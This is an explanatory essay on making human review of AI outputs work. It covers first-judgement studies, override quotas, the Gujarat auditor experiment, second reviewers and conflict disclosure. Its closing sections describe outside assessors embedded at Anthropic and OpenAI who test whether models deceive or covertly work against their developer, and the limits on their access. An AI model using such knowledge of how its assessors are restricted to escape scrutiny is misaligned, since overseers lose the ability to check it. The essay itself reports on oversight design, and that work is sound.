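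That gap could easily be chance, since each group had only 24 people (p of about 0.09 for the last set alone), so the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But judging first clearly did not protect these participants. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, and from the second set onwards were better than their final ones. They had often been right and then deferred to a failing AI. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and only six of the trial's 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse.

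In the last set, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound that did not match the recording, so they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the AI's errors.

Trainee teachers in China were better at resisting misleading AI advice when they made their own judgment before seeing it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them 12 classroom situations and asked them to choose a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. One, for example, treated a pupil who rarely spoke in class as uninterested, although the pupil took notes and finished the work. When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing the right plan and reason were 1.9 times as high for trainees who had judged first, and their odds of copying both parts of the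 bad advice were 60% lower.

When the advice was good, judging first made no statistically significant difference. The estimate was in the direction of harm, but the margin of error runs from 40% lower odds of a right answer to 13% higher. Yan's results therefore don't rule out that people who commit to an answer become too reluctant to accept a correction.

The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. A trainee who has chosen a reason can compare it with the AI's reason and return to the description of the pupil. Someone who thinks she heard a heart murmur has less evidence to weigh against a supposedly 96% accurate system that detects none. An employer might therefore ask reviewers to record their first judgement and the evidence for it, though neither study tested whether having that evidence makes the difference.

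Reviewers are often right to change their minds. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, each before seeing an AI's diagnosis. They disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and switched to its answer in 79% of those. With the AI's help, they corrected 384 mistakes and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. An employer who punished reviewers for changing their first answers would have discouraged more than eight times as many corrections as new errors.

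The first judgement is also easy to fake. A hurried reviewer can enter "normal" for every patient, wait for the AI's answer and copy it. Someone who checked her record would find an unlikely run of identical first answers, but without a check the faking would go unnoticed. Nobody in these studies had a quota or a bonus that rewarded agreement, so the studies show how the procedure affects people with little reason to cheat.

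The organisation can also withhold the AI's verdict so that reviewers can't simply rubber-stamp it. Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing only the search results and quotations it had found helped them without this effect. When people decided these cases and the AI decided the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the advantage disappeared as the fact-checkers gained experience, and the AI's choice of evidence could still mislead them.

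### Limits on overrides

Some organisations may want to limit overrides because each one uses something scarce, such as a supervisor's time or a hospital bed. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override the standard recommendation only a fixed number of times. She should use an override only if it does more good now than she could expect from saving it for later.

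Suppose a reviewer has one override left. Half of the outputs are right, 40% contain a minor error that causes a loss of 4, and 10% contain a serious error that causes a loss of 20. Saving the override for one more file is worth 3.6 on average (40% of 4 plus 10% of 20). If she finds a minor error with one file still to come, she should correct it, because 4 is more than 3.6. With two files still to come, the saved override is worth 5.4, so she should let the minor error stand.

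If every error cost the same, she would gain nothing by waiting for a worse one and should correct the first one she found. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that how often a reviewer should override depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their overall size, so multiplying every cost in the example by 1,000 would change none of her decisions.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Departures from the usual pattern became more common when places opened up, and peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This is consistent with people using up a limited allowance early. But the researchers inferred the usual pattern from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not necessarily overriding a recommendation they had seen. The researchers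 acknowledge that staffing and the timing of new applications could also explain the peaks.

Rationing makes less sense for correcting errors than for housing. Giving one household a place leaves fewer for the rest, but paying one valid insurance claim does not make the next one less valid. A limit on overrides would make a patient's cover depend on how many other mistakes the doctor had found that week, and would give the doctor a reason to stop looking once she had reached the limit.

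### Targets for the override rate

If an employer instead sets a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping, it creates a conflict of interest by rewarding reviewers for overriding outputs without good reason. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 outputs, of which ten are wrong, and must override at least 20. Even if she finds every error, she has to override ten sound outputs to reach the target. If the AI improves and makes only two errors, she has to override 18 sound ones.

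A maximum number of overrides creates the opposite conflict. If a reviewer may override no more than ten outputs and a fault in the AI produces 40 errors, at least 30 will get through, just when the organisation most needs her to object.

Setting the target at exactly the AI's error rate does not solve the problem. The reviewer can meet a target of ten by overriding ten outputs at random, without opening a file. On average, she would catch 0.5 errors and reverse 9.5 sound decisions. Any score based only on the number of overrides has this flaw.

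The UK regulator's early position was more careful. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI, and organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with it and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The requirement to demonstrate assessment matters because a careful reviewer of a good system would also routinely agree with it. A manager who drops that requirement because override rates are easier to count is again setting a target for overrides.

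An organisation can still use override rates to decide where to investigate, provided nobody's pay or job depends on them. If a reviewer's rate falls from 8% to 2% in a month, she may have stopped reading the outputs, or the developer may have fixed a common error. The organisation could find out which by planting errors, because she would keep catching them only if she was still reading.

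## Making the reviewer independent of the result

Bonuses, planted errors and time limits leave the employer in control of the reviewer, so an employer that profits from one verdict can design these measures to favour it. To prevent this, someone outside the organisation can choose and pay the reviewer, so that she gains nothing from either verdict. The organisation can also leave her interest in place and give a second person the opposite interest, as courts do with prosecutors and defence lawyers.

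### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence works comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state's environmental regulator, which worked with the researchers, requires many highly polluting industrial plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports the readings.

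Normally, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client. Plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they certified.

The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system.

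| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the readings | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of them, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

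The engineers came from independent colleges and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year, they also repeated readings at some plants in the usual system. The auditors there did not expect this, so the researchers could compare how honest the two groups were.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29% of cases. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors' readings had averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers', and the reform closed at least half of that gap. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

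Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously, and the effect remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. The reform therefore did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. This is unusually direct evidence of a conflict of interest, since a firm's skill is the same from plant to plant. The higher fee complicates this evidence slightly, because it also paid for laboratory work that the usual price did not cover.

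The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Suppose a plant can choose its auditor and would drop one who told the truth, so that he lost two more years of fees, or 48,000 rupees. If engineers checked one report in five and always exposed a lie, the penalty for lying would have to exceed 240,000 rupees, ten times the annual fee, to deter him. A much smaller penalty is enough if the plant cannot drop him, because he loses no business by telling the truth. But random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking readings, and if nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent them.

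### Which parts carry over to AI review

An insurance regulator could copy much of this. It could send each AI-recommended denial to a doctor chosen at random from an approved list, pay the doctors from a levy on insurers, and have other doctors recheck a sample of the files. Medicare's WISeR pilot already includes audits of the verdicts, but each contractor still arranges its own clinicians.

Repeat checks are in one respect easier for claims than for pollution, because a file stays the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day, but the results are harder to interpret. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs surgery, whereas two engineers who test the same wastewater should get nearly the same number. Paying doctors to match the second opinion would create an agreement score, with the same problems such scores cause for content moderators. The regulator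 could limit bonuses to clear cases and use the doubtful ones only to see whether a doctor's disagreements mostly favour one side.

The number of decisions also affects what share of them can be repeated. An audit team in Gujarat could take on at most 15 plants a year, while the claims doctor may decide 200 cases a day. Repeating 20% of them at six minutes each would take another doctor four hours a day. A 2% sample would take 24 minutes a day and still provide about 80 repeated reviews a month.

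Honest reports reduced pollution only because the regulator was likely to act on them. If an insurer ignores its reviewers' overrides when it updates its AI, independent reviewers will protect the patients whose files they read, but the AI will keep making the same mistakes.

Random assignment is the easiest part to adopt, and an organisation can use it internally. An engineer who chooses which colleague approves her AI-written code can pick a lenient one, much as the plants could with their auditors. Software could assign the reviewer at random instead.

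### A second reviewer with the opposite interest

Many banks accept that loan officers want to lend, so they employ other people who can refuse loans. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers had incentives to lend more. Risk managers earned a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. A loan officer could approve a safe-looking application alone, but a risk manager made the final decision on riskier ones. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed.

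A risk manager who is blamed for defaults and gains nothing from lending could protect himself by refusing every application. The bank discouraged this through an informal commitment that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications, and they accepted about 80%.

Borrowers just risky enough to need a risk manager's approval defaulted less often than slightly safer borrowers who didn't need it. The bank rated borrowers from 1 (best) to 12 (worst). From May 2009, among people borrowing 90% to 100% of a property's value, 4.36% of those rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6, who needed approval. Default rates also fell for the groups that began to need approval in May 2009, and other groups saw no similar drop. Berg estimates that involving a risk manager cut defaults by more than half, after allowing for loan officers who changed the data to avoid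 the risk manager.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 loans would default, and a risk manager refuses 200 of them. If he halves the default rate from 5% to 2.5%, 20 of the 800 approved loans will default, so 30 of the 200 he refused would have defaulted. That is 15%, three times the average, so he has chosen well. But the other 170 would have been repaid, and the default rate alone does not show whether the bank lost more by refusing them than it saved by refusing the 30.

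*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015), a University of St. Gallen study, found that requiring a second person's approval did not make credit ratings more informative overall. The study examined 10,568 ratings that loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small businesses. More than three quarters needed approval from a credit officer who had no stake in lending volumes and could change the rating. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed this approval, and credit officers marked them down again. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest to observe.

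For example, a loan officer who thinks a client deserves a 5 out of 8 might propose a 6 because he expects the credit officer to deduct a point. The client then gets the intended 5, and the bank has paid for a review that didn't improve the rating. A colleague who honestly proposes a 5 gets a 4 for his client, so he learns to exaggerate too.

Brown and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Berg's because small-business lending relies more on loan officers' discretion and impressions. A risk manager can see from the documents that a house needs repairs, but he has never met the shop owner whose competence the loan officer praises. The two studies also differ in that Brown and colleagues measured the quality of ratings, while Berg measured defaults on approved loans. Berg's evidence is probably stronger, because he could compare similar applications at one bank. Three of the Swiss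 banks that Brown and colleagues studied required approval for over 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so their comparison may partly reflect other differences between the banks.

A second reviewer of AI outputs is likely to be most useful if she can examine the evidence herself. If she sees only the first reviewer's summary, he has a reason to write it with her reaction in mind.

A second reviewer needs a different interest from the first. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match but allows both to work for the same employer under the same quota. Even without a conflict of interest, each may check less carefully because they rely on the other. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, two who work independently catch 96%. If each is less careful and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, which is less than one careful reviewer catches alone.

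### Moving reviewers between cases

A reviewer who has approved something has a reason to avoid finding fault with it later. Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied this problem in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), using records from a bank in Argentina that routinely moved loan officers to new borrowers. Berg explains that officers were reluctant to report bad news about a borrower they had dealt with for years, because the news reflected poorly on their earlier decisions.

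When officers expected to hand a borrower over to a colleague, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Hertzberg and his co-authors attribute this to career concerns, since reporting a problem hurts an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. The successor, unlike the Swiss credit officers, did not have to approve the report, so exaggerating it in advance would not have helped.

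An insurer could similarly give the claims doctor's files to a colleague every few months. The colleague would need time to look at old verdicts as well as new ones, and would at first know less about the AI's usual mistakes. It would also matter who chose the colleague. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but reports were often false, perhaps because the plant could also choose the next firm.

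### Why declaring a conflict can make advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

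Advisers who benefited from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than those who did not know.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, as the Swiss loan officers did. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had received a fair warning.

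Later experiments had mixed results. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but could feel more pressure to follow the advice because refusing it might look like an accusation. This pressure was weaker if they could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) found a more favourable result when advisers could choose to avoid the conflict. Advisers who would have had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and they gave better advice.

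A patient who learns that her insurer profits from denials can do little with the information. She cannot adjust a denial to allow for the insurer's bias, and appealing takes effort. Disclosure is more useful when it goes to a regulator that can inspect the files, or when an employer might drop a bonus plan that it would be embarrassed to publish.

### Institutionalised distrust

These remedies are all meant to limit the damage if reviewers fail. The legal scholar Johann Laux calls this approach "institutionalised distrust" in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democracies do not rely on officials being honest or competent, so they hold regular elections and let courts review officials' decisions. Laux argues that the institutions responsible for human oversight under the EU AI Act should not rely on overseers being honest or competent either.

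Laux proposes six principles. The table shows how they might apply to the doctor who reviews denials.

| Principle | Possible rule for the claims doctor |
|---|---|
| Justification | She gives reasons for her verdicts |
| Periodic mandates | She holds the job for a fixed term |
| Collective decisions | A colleague also reviews difficult claims |
| Limited powers | She does not decide appeals against her own verdicts |
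| Accountability and legal review | Patients can challenge her verdict in court |
| Transparency | The insurer publishes how its reviewers work |

Laux also distinguishes between a human whose decision is needed for an output to take effect and one who can correct it afterwards. The claims doctor has the first role, and a doctor who hears appeals has the second. If the same insurer employs both on the same terms, the appeal may be subject to the same conflict of interest as the original decision.

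The proposals come from democratic theory rather than experiments, and they could defeat their own purpose if carried out badly. If the doctor's employer can renew her fixed term, it can also decline to renew it because she overrides the AI too often. A single long, non-renewable term would avoid this, though she might still want a good reference from the employer.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

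AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine work that only their own staff used to see, including evidence that may influence release decisions. Outside assessors used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing then is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures.

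In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside assessors access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. The six METR staff use Anthropic's offices and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

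OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research describes its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
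|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |

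OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the assessors learn. It must approve the participating Transluce staff, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots. She added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

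OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo Research and Transluce publish. Apollo can report what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The public will learn nothing directly from Transluce about harm that such a model could cause before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

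Apollo Research and Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions affect their conclusions. Disclosure may work better here than it did with the coin jar, because readers who know that evidence is missing can treat a reassuring conclusion with more caution, though they still have to guess how much more.

### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's terms have become less restrictive during 2026. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it.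 For METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

The October review shows that an assessor can criticise a company that has the power to silence it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes in response to its comments. They had not yet received the new employee-like access and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They could therefore judge the report's reasoning but had little chance to find evidence the report left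 out.

The November review shows what greater access can add. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private report was less certain and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had seen only the public report would have struggled to challenge its wording, and readers still cannot check METR's reasoning in full.

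### What independence costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. METR's reviews appeared in October and November but covered models from July, and OpenAI released several new models in September alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense if a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. But if the company keeps using the model in the meantime, the people at risk are the last to learn of the problem.

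Outside reviewers also know less than insiders. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because any certified firm could measure any plant's wastewater, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, which is partly why METR works at both companies. Even a skilled outside assessor may not know which records to ask for.

Working inside the company helps with this but can weaken independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, pointing out that it has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that in accounting, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who believe that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with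 a client. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. However, those auditors spent only three days a year at each plant.

AI companies choose their own assessors, so the assessors' incentives are still closer to those under Gujarat's usual system than to those under the reformed one. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes one secondary interest, but it exists to study AI models, so access is valuable to it. An assessor that loses access loses its best evidence and perhaps some of its influence, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company.

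Anthropic has compared the METR team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. A bank cannot dismiss an examiner over a report it dislikes, but Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. In a closer copy of the Gujarat reform, a regulator would choose the assessors, pay them from a fund that all the companies supported, and give them a legal right to stay, and a second team would repeat some of their work.

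The timing of the current agreements may put pressure on assessors. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end in January, and the two organisations intend to begin a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating its next period of access while it writes up its findings from the first.
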